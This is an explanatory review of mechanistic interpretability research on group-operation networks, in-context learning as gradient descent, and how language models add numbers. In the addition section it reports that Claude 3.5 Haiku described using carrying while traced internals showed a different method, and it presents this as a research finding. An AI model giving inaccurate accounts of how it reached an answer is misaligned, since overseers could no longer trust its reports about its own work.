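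In their account, each neuron belongs to an ordered pair of vectors from such a set, and several neurons sometimes share a pair and act as one. Five vectors give 25 pairs, one for each statement of the form "i goes to j". They prove that a list of stored numbers has this form exactly when it is both constant on cosets and built from one irreducible representation. For a single list, therefore, the new account adds nothing to the two older ones combined.

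The new claims are that all the neurons for one set of vectors use the same stored values, arranged differently, and that a neuron's output weights depend on the same pair of vectors as its inputs. In the example, the neuron for "2 goes to 3" would also use the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, but would apply them to where the first permutation sends 2 and to the element the second sends to 3.

These claims are enough to explain why the network answers correctly. Up to scale, a neuron's output weight is −0.8 for answers that agree with its statement and 0.2 for the others. Each answer's score is therefore the same constant minus the outputs of the five neurons whose statements it agrees with. For the correct answer, all five neurons output zero because their sums cancel. For a wrong answer, the five sums still add up to zero, but they aren't all zero, so at least one is positive and its neuron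 fires, which always gives the wrong answer a lower score. The argument requires the five stored values to be different, but it doesn't matter what they are.

For example, if both inputs are the identity, the correct answer is the identity. An answer that swaps 1 and 2 matches the neuron for "1 goes to 2", whose sum is 4 − 2 = 2, and the neuron for "2 goes to 1", whose sum is −2. Only the first fires, so the answer scores 2 below the correct one. An answer that swaps 1 and 5 scores 8 below it. The smallest gap between the correct answer and a wrong one is 2 for all 14,400 input pairs, because changing the inputs only changes which wrong answer has which gap.

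Wu and colleagues prove that the correct answer scores highest for the standard representation and others like it, but give only a rough argument for the rest. In their account, the network's steps are to look up two numbers for each neuron, add them, apply ReLU and take a weighted sum. The network doesn't multiply one input's matrix by the other's. Representation theory explains which numbers training has stored and why the sums give the correct answer.

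This account also explains the networks' success differently from the trace account. Swapping 1 with 2 leaves three numbers in place, and so does swapping 1 with 5, so the two wrong answers have the same trace. But in the example, one scores 2 below the correct answer and the other scores 8 below. With these stored values, the trace would account for only about 53% of the variance in the logits.

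In the networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on S5, the traces often fitted poorly. They explained 84.8% of the variance in the main network, but only 39%, 59% and 60% in three others. Chughtai and colleagues attributed the shortfall to ReLU's inability to multiply matrices exactly. If Wu and colleagues are right, even a network that follows the method perfectly should show a shortfall.

The account also explains why networks learn some representations more often than others. S5 has two representations with 4 × 4 matrices, the standard one and another that multiplies each standard matrix by the permutation's sign. Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to learn the two about equally often, but the standard one was much more common. Wu and colleagues point out that the smallest set of vectors for the standard representation has five members and needs 25 neurons, while the smallest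 set for the other has ten and needs 100. The representation with 6 × 6 matrices needs at least 20 vectors and therefore 400 neurons, more than the 128 available, and it appeared in none of 50 of Chughtai and colleagues' networks.

### What the guarantees showed

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and tested the explanations with compact proofs, which guarantee accuracy without trying every input. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates the correct answer's lead over the other answers. It then calculates the most that the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones. The real network must be right wherever the lead exceeds this maximum. On the paired-vector account, the lead is the same for every input pair, so the program needs to run the idealised network only once.

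Trying every input took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that the networks were almost perfectly accurate. The program based on the paired-vector account took 0.75 seconds. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, and its average guarantee across all 100 was 50.4%. The 0.75 seconds doesn't include finding the vectors, which the researchers did several times for each network, keeping the version with the best guarantee. Keeping the best one was legitimate because the program never guarantees more than the true accuracy, even if the explanation is wrong.

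The average is misleading on its own because most guarantees were either close to 100% or exactly 0%. When the researchers inspected the failures, they found that another 45 networks didn't fit their account. The remaining 55, which included all the networks with strong guarantees, averaged 91.7%.

The networks that didn't fit the account differed from it in two ways. In some, the neurons for one set of vectors didn't share the same stored values. Each neuron could still cancel on its own coset, but the argument that the lead is the same for every input no longer held. These networks had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a poorer solution. In others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Wu and colleagues speculate that such a network approximates the full sum, as Yip and colleagues described for modular addition, but they don't claim to understand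 it.

All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams described. Checking only whether neurons used a single representation and tracked cosets would have revealed nothing unusual about the 45 that Wu and colleagues couldn't explain. Wu's team learned that their understanding was incomplete when they tried and failed to prove the networks accurate. A larger share of networks didn't fit the account for some other groups, including 78% of those trained on the even permutations of five numbers.

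The coset account gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. Its idealised networks favoured the correct answer, but the possible difference from the real network was always larger than the correct answer's lead. The program had to use the worst case for everything the account doesn't specify, such as how strongly a neuron responds when its two numbers don't cancel. The account also leaves out the constant that these networks add to each logit, so the researchers trained networks without it, but the guarantees were no better.

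Wu and colleagues warn against treating a guarantee of 0% (a "vacuous" bound) as strong evidence that an explanation is wrong, because whoever turned the informal explanation into a program may have made harsher assumptions than necessary. The coset account shows why the warning matters, since the cosets are real and the guarantee was still 0%. That result is better evidence that the account is incomplete, which the hypothetical neuron with values of 0.01 and −0.01 shows independently.

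### Interventions on a network without cosets

Stander and colleagues had supported their account with a series of interventions, which they said gave them confidence that they understood the mechanism. The network failed when they swapped the numbers stored for the two inputs, or reversed the signs of one input's numbers. It kept working when they reversed the signs for both inputs, as expected if the neurons depend on cancellation. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value reduced the loss. Noise that pushed the neurons' inputs upwards did more harm than noise that pushed them downwards, which they took to show that zero is the threshold for belonging to a coset.

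Wu and colleagues got similar results when they repeated these interventions on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the integers modulo 53 don't divide into the exact cosets the account requires.

| Intervention | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two inputs' stored numbers | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs for both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
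| Reverse the signs for one input | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise that averages +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise that averages −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The networks for addition modulo 53 had less training and were less robust to noise, but every intervention had the same kind of effect on both groups. Replacing ReLU with |x| helps in both cases because only the absolute-value half of each ReLU remains when the network adds up its neurons. The replacement roughly doubles that half, which widens the correct answer's lead. Stander and colleagues had listed this improvement among the findings that the matrix account doesn't predict. It does count against a simple version of that account, but it can't be evidence for cosets if it also appears in networks for a group without them.

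Wu and colleagues conclude that interventions like these could have provided strong evidence against the coset account but provide only weak evidence for it. The interventions in the table changed all the neurons in the same way, so they didn't test the account's most distinctive claim, that a particular neuron responds to a particular coset.

Wu and colleagues ran a more demanding intervention, replacing each network's weights with the ones their explanation predicts. The loss fell in every case. Because the replacement weights incorporate the claims about shared values and pairs of vectors, this is better evidence for their account than the earlier interventions were for cosets. However, they did this only for the 55 networks that they had already inspected and found to fit the account.

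## Learning from examples in the prompt, described as gradient descent

A network trained on modular addition learns a single task, and its method stays fixed once training ends. A language model can also learn a task from its prompt. If the prompt gives three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the model may translate the fourth without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

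Developers train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In 2022, two teams proposed that a transformer also uses gradient descent to fit a small model to the examples in its prompt, and then answers with that model, within one forward pass (a single run from input to output).

Both teams studied linear regression, using a setup from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). Each input is a list of 20 numbers, and its answer is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by its own hidden weight. A prompt gives several inputs with their answers, then a new input for the network to answer. The hidden weights change from prompt to prompt, so the network can't memorise them.

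### One step, worked with numbers

The simplest version has one number per input and one hidden weight. Suppose the prompt gives the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks about 3. For N examples, gradient descent tries to reduce half the mean squared error of a weight w:

L(w) = (1/2N) × the sum of (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

The slope of L is the average of (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, which is each example's error times its input. One step subtracts η times the slope from w, where η is the step size. If w starts at 0, the errors are −2 and −4. Multiplying them by the inputs gives −2 and −8, so the slope is their average, −5. With a step size of 0.4, w moves from 0 to 2, and the prediction for 3 is 2 × 3 = 6.

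Attention can get the same answer directly. Ordinary attention compares the new input with each example and passes the comparisons through a function called softmax, which makes them positive and scales them to add up to one. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, removed the softmax, which leaves linear attention. A linear layer can multiply each example's answer by its input and by the new input, add up the products, and scale the total by η/N, which is 0.2 here:

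0.2 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 0.2 × 30 = 6

They proved that this works for any set of examples, including inputs with many numbers. The two calculations are the same sum with different brackets:

Gradient descent: (η/N × the sum of yᵢxᵢ) × new input

Attention: η/N × the sum of yᵢ(xᵢ × new input)

Gradient descent first finds the weight, 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2, and then multiplies it by 3. Attention first compares 3 with each old input, which gives 3 and 6, two numbers that gradient descent never computes. It then combines these with the old answers, without forming the weight 2. If the next question is about 5, someone using gradient descent can reuse the 2, while the attention layer has to compare 5 with each old input.

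### Whether the layer does gradient descent

The best case against describing the layer as doing gradient descent is that the quantities that define gradient descent are missing. The layer has no weight to adjust. It doesn't have to compute errors either, because with a starting weight of 0 the errors are just the answers with their signs reversed. It adds up the example answers in proportion to how well their inputs match the new input. Statisticians call this kernel smoothing, and von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a single layer does exactly this. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* used nearly the same sum as a simple baseline, which estimates the hidden weights by averaging each answer times its input. This equals one gradient step from zero with a step size of 1, but calculating it doesn't require the idea of a gradient.

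The best case for the gradient descent description comes from stacking layers. With a step size of 0.2, gradient descent moves the weight from 0 to 1 and then to 1.5, so its predictions for 3 are 3 and then 4.5. In the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, the first layer also predicts 3. It also subtracts its predictions for the examples from their answers, so 2 and 4 become 1 and 2. The second layer applies the same sum to these remainders and adds 0.1 × (1 × 1 × 3 + 2 × 2 × 3) = 1.5, for a total of 4.5. After every layer, the network therefore holds the same prediction and the same remaining errors (apart from their signs) as gradient descent after the same number of steps, although it never holds the weight. *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* (2023) calls changing the targets instead of the weights "unnatural" to work with, which is an objection about convenience.

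A defender can add that in linear attention, the programmer chooses the order of multiplication. The code could multiply the answers by the old inputs first, and the weight 2 would then appear in the computer's memory without any change to the trained network or its outputs. It would be odd if that choice determined whether the network does gradient descent. This argument doesn't apply to ordinary attention, because softmax has to act on each comparison before the answers are combined.

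Each side is right at some level of detail. Gradient descent correctly describes the steps of the constructed stack when each layer counts as one gradient step, because the predictions and remaining errors match after every step. The textbook version of gradient descent is wrong as a description of the individual multiplications. A single layer has no intermediate states at the coarser level, so calling it gradient descent mainly explains why its sum gives good predictions. The sum moves the predictions in the direction that reduces the error on the examples.

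### What the trained networks contained

The construction shows what a transformer can do. To find out what training produces, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear layer on prompts with ten examples of ten numbers each, then compared it with the constructed layer with its best step size. On 10,000 new problems, the two layers made almost identical predictions, which changed in almost the same way when the new input changed.

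These results compare only outputs, and the researchers note that the underlying algorithms could still differ, so they also compared the weights. After they corrected for an arbitrary scale factor, the trained weights closely matched the constructed ones, and a layer with weights halfway between the two performed as well as either. The trained and constructed layers also lost accuracy in the same way when inputs came from a wider range than in training. Because the weights match so closely, almost nothing about the layer's arithmetic is unknown, and the only remaining disagreement is over what to call it.

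Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent. Their behaviour fitted a variant that the researchers named GD++, which shrinks the inputs most in the directions where the examples vary most, so that a single step size suits all directions better. When a network applied one layer twice, its weights again matched a construction. For a network with five different layers, the researchers tuned ten numbers (a step size and a shrinking strength for each layer) and got almost perfect agreement in the outputs, but this time averaging the trained and constructed weights increased the error. The good evidence for this network is therefore about its outputs, and the ten adjustable numbers made a close fit easier to get.

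Ordinary attention fitted less well, and a single softmax layer could not match one gradient step. The researchers also trained a two-layer network on prompts that listed inputs and answers as separate items, as text would. It performed as well as one step of gradient descent, but not as well as two. Shortly before its performance improved, the first layer's output at each position began to depend strongly on the next position. This change in an intermediate state suggests that the first layer copies each answer to the position of its input so that the second layer can use them together.

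### Looking for the missing weight

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) also proved that a transformer can do gradient descent, but its construction does form the weight, w. The construction writes w into the network's internal numbers, computes an example's error, updates w, and multiplies the updated w by the new input. A second construction in the paper solves the regression exactly.

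They then trained ordinary transformers with up to 16 layers. On inputs of eight numbers, the best of these gave predictions very close to those of least squares, the exact best fit to the examples. One step of gradient descent matched the transformers' predictions much less well. When the researchers added noise to the answers, the predictions followed ridge regression, which shrinks the estimated weights towards zero. The amount of shrinkage that matched best was always the amount statistical theory recommends for that level of noise. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares.

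All these comparisons concern outputs, and Akyürek and colleagues place them at Marr's computational level. We should expect any network that trains successfully to match the best possible predictor, since training rewards small errors whatever steps produce them. The statistical argument explains well why the network makes these predictions, but not how it computes them.

To look for evidence of the steps, the researchers trained a small extra network, called a probe, to predict two quantities from the transformer's internal numbers. These were the sum over the examples of each input times its answer, which is 2 + 8 = 10 in the example above, and the least-squares weight, which is 2. On inputs of four numbers, the probe could recover the sum by about layer 7 and the weight by about layer 12, but could recover neither accurately from the input layer. Probes did significantly worse at recovering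 the sums from a control transformer whose prompts all used the same hidden weights, so that it had nothing to learn from the examples.

This is the best evidence from either team that a trained transformer forms anything like the weight 2, but it doesn't favour gradient descent over an exact solution, because both use the sum. The probes needed to be nonlinear to work well, whereas the constructions store these quantities in a form that a linear probe could read. A quantity that a probe can recover may also play no part in the answer, like a running total that a program only displays, so checking whether the transformer uses these quantities would take an intervention.

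### A faster method

In the example, the exact weight is 10 divided by 5, where 5 is the sum of the squared inputs. With many numbers per input, dividing becomes inverting a matrix, which is harder. Iterative Newton's method starts with a guess m for 1/5 and repeatedly replaces it with 2m − 5m². Starting from 0.1, the next guesses are 0.15, 0.1875 and 0.1992, and multiplying each by 10 gives an estimate of the weight.

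| Steps after reaching a weight of 1 | Gradient descent, step size 0.2 | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 1.992 |
| 7 | 1.992 | 2.000 |

Newton's method gets as far in one, two and three steps as gradient descent does in one, three and seven. A single prediction based on a weight of 1.875 would fit both methods, so only the progress made at each step distinguishes them.

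Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, measured how quickly predictions improved from layer to layer in a 12-layer transformer with ordinary attention. They kept the trained network fixed and fitted a new output stage to each layer, so that every layer gave a prediction. For each layer, they found how many steps of gradient descent, and how many of Newton's method, produced the most similar errors. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer matched about three more iterations of Newton's method than the layer before it. The matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

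They repeated the test on problems where the inputs varied 100 times as much in some directions as in others. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, while the transformer matched about 21 Newton iterations, as it had on the easier problems.

These results are strong evidence that the layers of this network do not each take one plain gradient step. The evidence about intermediate states comes only from predictions that a newly fitted output stage makes from each layer, so it doesn't show what happens inside a layer. The transformer's errors were similar to those of both methods (0.991 for Newton's method and 0.957 for gradient descent, where 1 is a perfect match), so the argument depends on how quickly the predictions improve from layer to layer.

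Fu and colleagues claim only that the network approximates some second-order method, meaning one that takes account of how the slope of the error changes. They don't claim that it runs Newton's method itself, because BFGS, another fast method, also kept pace with the network. They proved that a transformer can run k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers. A 12-layer network built this way would complete four iterations, far fewer than the 21 that the trained network matched, so the trained network must be doing something else.

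Fu and colleagues disagree with von Oswald and colleagues less than it seems. Von Oswald and colleagues' GD++ also corrects for differences between directions, and calculates the correction from the examples in the prompt. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) offers an explanation for why transformers perform like Newton's method on linear data. Fu and colleagues describe its result in a footnote, saying that a variant of gradient descent can reach second-order speed by implicitly approximating the matrix inverse. They count this as support for their view, but someone who prefers the gradient-descent account could do the same. A network that ran this variant would fit both labels, so the label matters less than which quantities each layer computes. The two teams also studied different networks, since most of von Oswald and colleagues' results are for linear attention.

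### Language models trained on text

The networks discussed so far were all trained on prompts made up of regression problems. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen, Mishra and Khashabi object that this shows only what transformers can do when they are trained for in-context learning. Ordinary language models are trained to predict text, and their ability to learn from prompts emerges as a by-product.

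Shen and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, on four text-classification tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic. They put up to eight examples in the prompt. Separately, they used gradient descent to adjust the model's weights on the same examples, then asked the questions without examples in the prompt. They counted the two procedures as equivalent only if the outputs were always the same. Identical outputs would have shown only weak equivalence, since the procedures could still have used different steps, but a difference in outputs is enough to rule out equivalence.

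The prompted model's outputs differed from the retrained model's. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but reordering the examples in the prompt changed LLaMA's answers considerably. They changed more than the answers of models trained with variants of gradient descent that can depend on order. When the researchers compared the ten words or word fragments that each version rated most likely to come next, two orderings of the same prompt shared more of them than the prompted and retrained models did. Retraining on eight examples gave accuracies of only 36% to 49%. Retraining on 512 raised this to 65% to 75%, about what prompting achieved with far fewer examples.

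This is good evidence against the claim that prompting a language model amounts to retraining it, which Shen and colleagues attribute to a 2023 paper by Damai Dai and colleagues. It is weaker evidence against the proposal by von Oswald and colleagues that the network fits a small model inside itself. Shen and colleagues tried to imitate this by retraining just one part of a single layer and again found a gap, but they say they couldn't search every part of the network where such a model might be. The argument from order is also inconclusive, because in a language model the internal numbers for each example depend on the text before it. Reordering the examples therefore changes the data that an inner model would learn from, and gradient descent on that data could give different answers even if the procedure itself did not depend on order.

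They also looked at the weights. The construction of von Oswald and colleagues needs matrices in which over 99.99% of the entries are zero, and LLaMA's have far fewer zeros. But von Oswald and colleagues had noted that only certain products of the matrices need to match, so counting the zeros in each matrix separately doesn't rule out the construction. A more serious problem is that the construction divides by the number of examples, and it isn't clear how a language model would get that number.

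### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof by Kwangjun Ahn and colleagues that a transformer trained on such problems performs, at its best, one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which adjusts the step for different directions. The proof helps explain why training finds that solution, but it applies to simplified networks. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers with ordinary attention may learn to classify inputs by a form of gradient descent, and *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) extends the gradient-descent account to logistic regression, another classification method.

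Researchers still disagree about whether transformers learn from examples in the prompt by gradient descent. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, calls the idea that each layer takes one gradient step "a still-debated hypothesis". *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) finds that there is no settled theory of why in-context learning succeeds, even for the kinds of problem on which transformers reportedly do well.

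*When Context Sticks* (2026) lists several other accounts. In one, a transformer performs implicit Bayesian inference, meaning that it uses the examples to work out which task is likely and predicts accordingly. This account can be compatible with gradient descent, because it can specify which prediction is best given the examples without specifying how the network computes it. Akyürek and colleagues found networks whose outputs matched the Bayesian prediction, but did not establish the steps the networks took. Two other accounts concern mechanisms. Induction heads are attention heads that help match and retrieve earlier patterns in the prompt, and function vectors are compact representations of a task that a few heads pass along. Researchers found evidence of both by studying circuits and attention heads, not by comparing transformers with regression methods.

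A finding from 2024 also casts doubt on the comparisons of outputs. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* cites experiments on linear regression with adversarial attacks, which are changes to a prompt designed to cause a wrong answer. Attacks that worked on one transformer transferred poorly to classical methods and to other transformers trained from different random starting points. If all these systems computed their answers in exactly the same way, an attack that worked on one should work on the rest. A transformer that closely matches least squares on ordinary prompts may therefore not match it on unusual ones, and two transformers that both match it on ordinary prompts may still compute their answers differently.

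## Addition in language models and the method they say they use

Unlike the small networks trained on modular addition or regression, a language model can describe its own method in words. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared one such description, given by the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a trace of what happened inside the model. The model answered 95 when asked for 36 + 59. When asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), "carried the 1", and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

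Schools teach this method, and it correctly explains why the answer is 95. The steps that the researchers traced were different.

### Two paths to 95

To trace the steps, the researchers trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made of 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can name. They then worked out which features had contributed to the answer and which other features they had acted through. The substitute only approximates the model, so a trace is a hypothesis that the researchers had to test on the model itself.

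The trace had two main paths, one for the sum's approximate size and one for its last digit. In the first, a feature for adding something near 57 fed into one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which fed into one for sums near 92. In the second, a feature for adding a number ending in 9 fed into one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which fed into one for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths single out 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

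This works for any sum because different numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart. If the last digit is right and the estimate is off by less than 5, only one number fits. This explains why the traced steps work, and the explanation doesn't involve carrying.

The model's reply was partly accurate. Like many people, the model has memorised the sums of single digits, and it looked up the sum of 6 and 9. But the school method carries the 1 from 15 to the tens column, turning 8 into 9. In the trace, the last-digit path produced only the 5, and the 9 came from the estimate of the whole sum.

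A feature that responds only to pairs of digits that sum to 5 needs the lookup step, which first deals with more specific combinations. A feature adds up a contribution from each number and fires when the total is high enough. If it took the two digits directly and fired for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would also have to fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5, because those two pairs use the same four contributions.

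### How the researchers checked the trace

The model might have used one method for a sum on its own and another in conversation, so Lindsey and colleagues also traced its answer of 95 in the conversation. They found the same set of features.

The researchers also found the lookup feature for 6 and 9 active in text with no explicit sum. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year of publication, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the lookup feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. In the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, and suppressing those for the final 9 changed it to 91, a result with no obvious explanation.

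These results are good evidence that the last digit comes from the lookup feature. They are weaker evidence about whether the model carries, because 9 + 9 = 18 also carries a 1, so a model that used the school method could have answered 98 too. The best evidence against carrying is that suppressing the last-digit features left the size path mostly intact, including the estimate near 92. If the tens digit depended on a carried 1, interfering with the ones digit should have disturbed it.

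A more decisive test would swap in the lookup feature for 1 and 2, which sum to 3 with nothing to carry. A model that used carrying would then answer 83, while the two-path account predicts 93, the number ending in 3 that is closest to 92.

The traced account takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why attention moves the two numbers to where the model adds them. It also doesn't explain how the model recognises that a journal reference requires addition. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from the successes.

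The two paths also depend on how the researchers grouped the features by hand. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes an attempt to automate this grouping on about 200 addition prompts. Only 12 of the 1,885 resulting groups had names that referred to an arithmetic mechanism. Most names were too specific, such as a particular digit, or too vague, such as "numeric context".

The features are probably not artifacts of the substitute network, though, because *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports individual neurons in another model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, that track the ones digit or the tens digit of a sum.

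### Numbers on several circles

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe language models' addition in terms of circles, like those in the small modular addition networks. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2%, and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" reports that the models it studied represent each number by its position on a line and on four circles. The positions on the circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The paper calls this combination of line and circles a helix.

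| Circle repeats every | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum | Possible answers from 0 to 198 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Odd numbers |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Numbers ending in 0 or 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | Numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | 95 and 195 |

The line, which tracks size, rules out 195. In exact arithmetic, the line and the largest circle would be enough, but neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 3.6° apart, compared with 36° on the circle of 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that the circles protect against noise. They fitted a line to GPT-J's numbers almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but for answers under 100, adding positions along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself.

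To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers ran it on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal representation of that number with the fitted helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's logit by 7.21, which is 86% of the 8.34 increase from copying in the real activations. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the result doesn't come just from fitting a flexible curve.

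In this account, attention heads copy both helices to the last position in the prompt, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to answer 80% of the prompts when the rest were held at their average values. Replacing these neurons' inputs with fitted waves preserved roughly 75% of that performance.

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this procedure the Clock, and they treat the helix for the sum as compelling evidence for it. But a Pizza network also arrives at the position of the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they couldn't isolate how the model gets from the two inputs to the sum, and that its use of the angle-addition identities is a hypothesis. The evidence therefore supports their claims about the coordinates and the order of the stages, but not about the multiplication that distinguishes a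 Clock from a Pizza.

Their account helps explain GPT-J's mistakes. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the last stage. GPT-J's logits repeat strongly every 10 numbers, so answers that are off by 10 also score highly, and a general bias toward smaller numbers makes the low ones more common. Failing to carry could also produce low answers, such as 85 for 36 + 59, but such errors should then be more common when the ones digits sum to 10 or more, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference.

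### A collection of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of a general algorithm. They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on all four basic operations, mostly with numbers up to 300.

Activation patching in Llama3-8B identified the parts of the model that matter most for arithmetic. With everything else fixed at its average activation, these parts preserved 96% of the model's performance, measured by how close the correct answer's logit came to the highest logit. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough for high performance.

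When a model computes 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron fires because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons respond to a property of one input, such as being even, and often pass information on to later layers. Each neuron contributes a little to the correct answer's score, and together they make it the most likely output.

The researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of heuristic. When they switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the prompts it applies to fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other prompts. Switching off neurons from all the heuristics that apply to a given prompt reduced accuracy more than switching off the same number of neurons that don't apply to it. This shows that the neurons matter for the sums to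 which their assigned heuristics apply.

The labels are approximate, though. Nikankin and colleagues assigned a neuron to a heuristic if the prompts it responded to most strongly overlapped at least 60% with the prompts that fit the heuristic. They also acknowledge that they looked for patterns people can recognise, which may not be the ones the model uses.

They predicted that the model would fail on prompts that too few heuristics covered, but the prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right. On the prompts it got wrong, the matching neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. This helps explain why the model fails but doesn't predict which wrong number it will give.

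### Whether the accounts conflict

Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference in models can't fully explain their disagreement. But Kantamneni and Tegmark did most of their detailed work on GPT-J, while Nikankin and colleagues focused on Llama3-8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark found weaker evidence for a helix representing the sum in Llama3.1-8B and suspected that this model also uses other methods.

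The teams also describe different parts of the computation. Kantamneni and Tegmark mainly describe the numbers that pass between layers, while Nikankin and colleagues describe the individual neurons that read those numbers. Nikankin and colleagues treat a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 as a heuristic, but in Kantamneni and Tegmark's account the same neuron reads the circle of 10. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the last-digit path has the same role as that circle, and the size path has roughly the same role as the line and the circle of 100. The two-path account also predicts errors of 10, because a poor estimate of the sum's size would leave the last digit right.

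The accounts differ over whether the later neurons share an intermediate result. If they all use one representation of the sum, rotating its circle of 10 by one step should shift their contributions together, but if many of them work directly from the two inputs, those neurons should be unaffected. Evidence from GPT-J somewhat favours a shared representation. At some layers, inserting a fitted helix of the sum, with only nine coordinates, restored the correct answer better than a general-purpose summary with 27.

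*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that what is called "the" addition circuit is really several parallel computations, each of which is ambiguous until the others are taken into account. On this view, a model can have a single method when described coarsely and several partial methods when described in more detail. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the partial methods share a representation of the sum.

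*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) proposes that Llama also uses ordinary addition for days, months and hours. To find the month six months after August, it would compute 8 + 6 = 14 and then convert 14 to February. Rotation around a circle of 12 months correctly explains why February is the answer, but according to this account the model doesn't use it.

Other results suggest we should be careful about generalising. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3.2-1B trained further on arithmetic. At the position where the model answers, a linear probe recovered the last digits of the two inputs with 87.0% and 98.1% accuracy, but the last digit of the sum with only 12.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The sum might still be there in a form that a linear probe can't read, but this model doesn't fit the simple account in which the circle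 of 10 turns to the answer.

We also can't conclude that language models never represent carries. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that, in sums of several numbers, a model's internal states cluster by the digit it is about to output, then separate within each cluster by the carry coming into that column. But for a given output digit, the carry determines the last digit of the column's total before the carry is added. For example, if the output digit is 5, that total must end in 5 with no carry, or in 4 with a carry of 1. The separation could therefore reflect the column total instead of a carry that the model computed and used.

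How a model adds also depends on how it divides up its input. The models in the two earlier studies read a number such as 59 as a single symbol, whereas Gemma-2-9B reads each digit separately and must also combine them somehow. All the models discussed here are small or no longer recent, so none of these results shows how the most capable current systems add.

### What would show that a stated method is the real one

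Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model's reply was wrong because it learned to explain addition in a different way from how it learned to add. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, which usually describe carrying, while its method of adding emerged as training adjusted its weights. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) supports the idea that such reports are generic. It found that models' statements about themselves describe other models about as well as they describe the models that made them.

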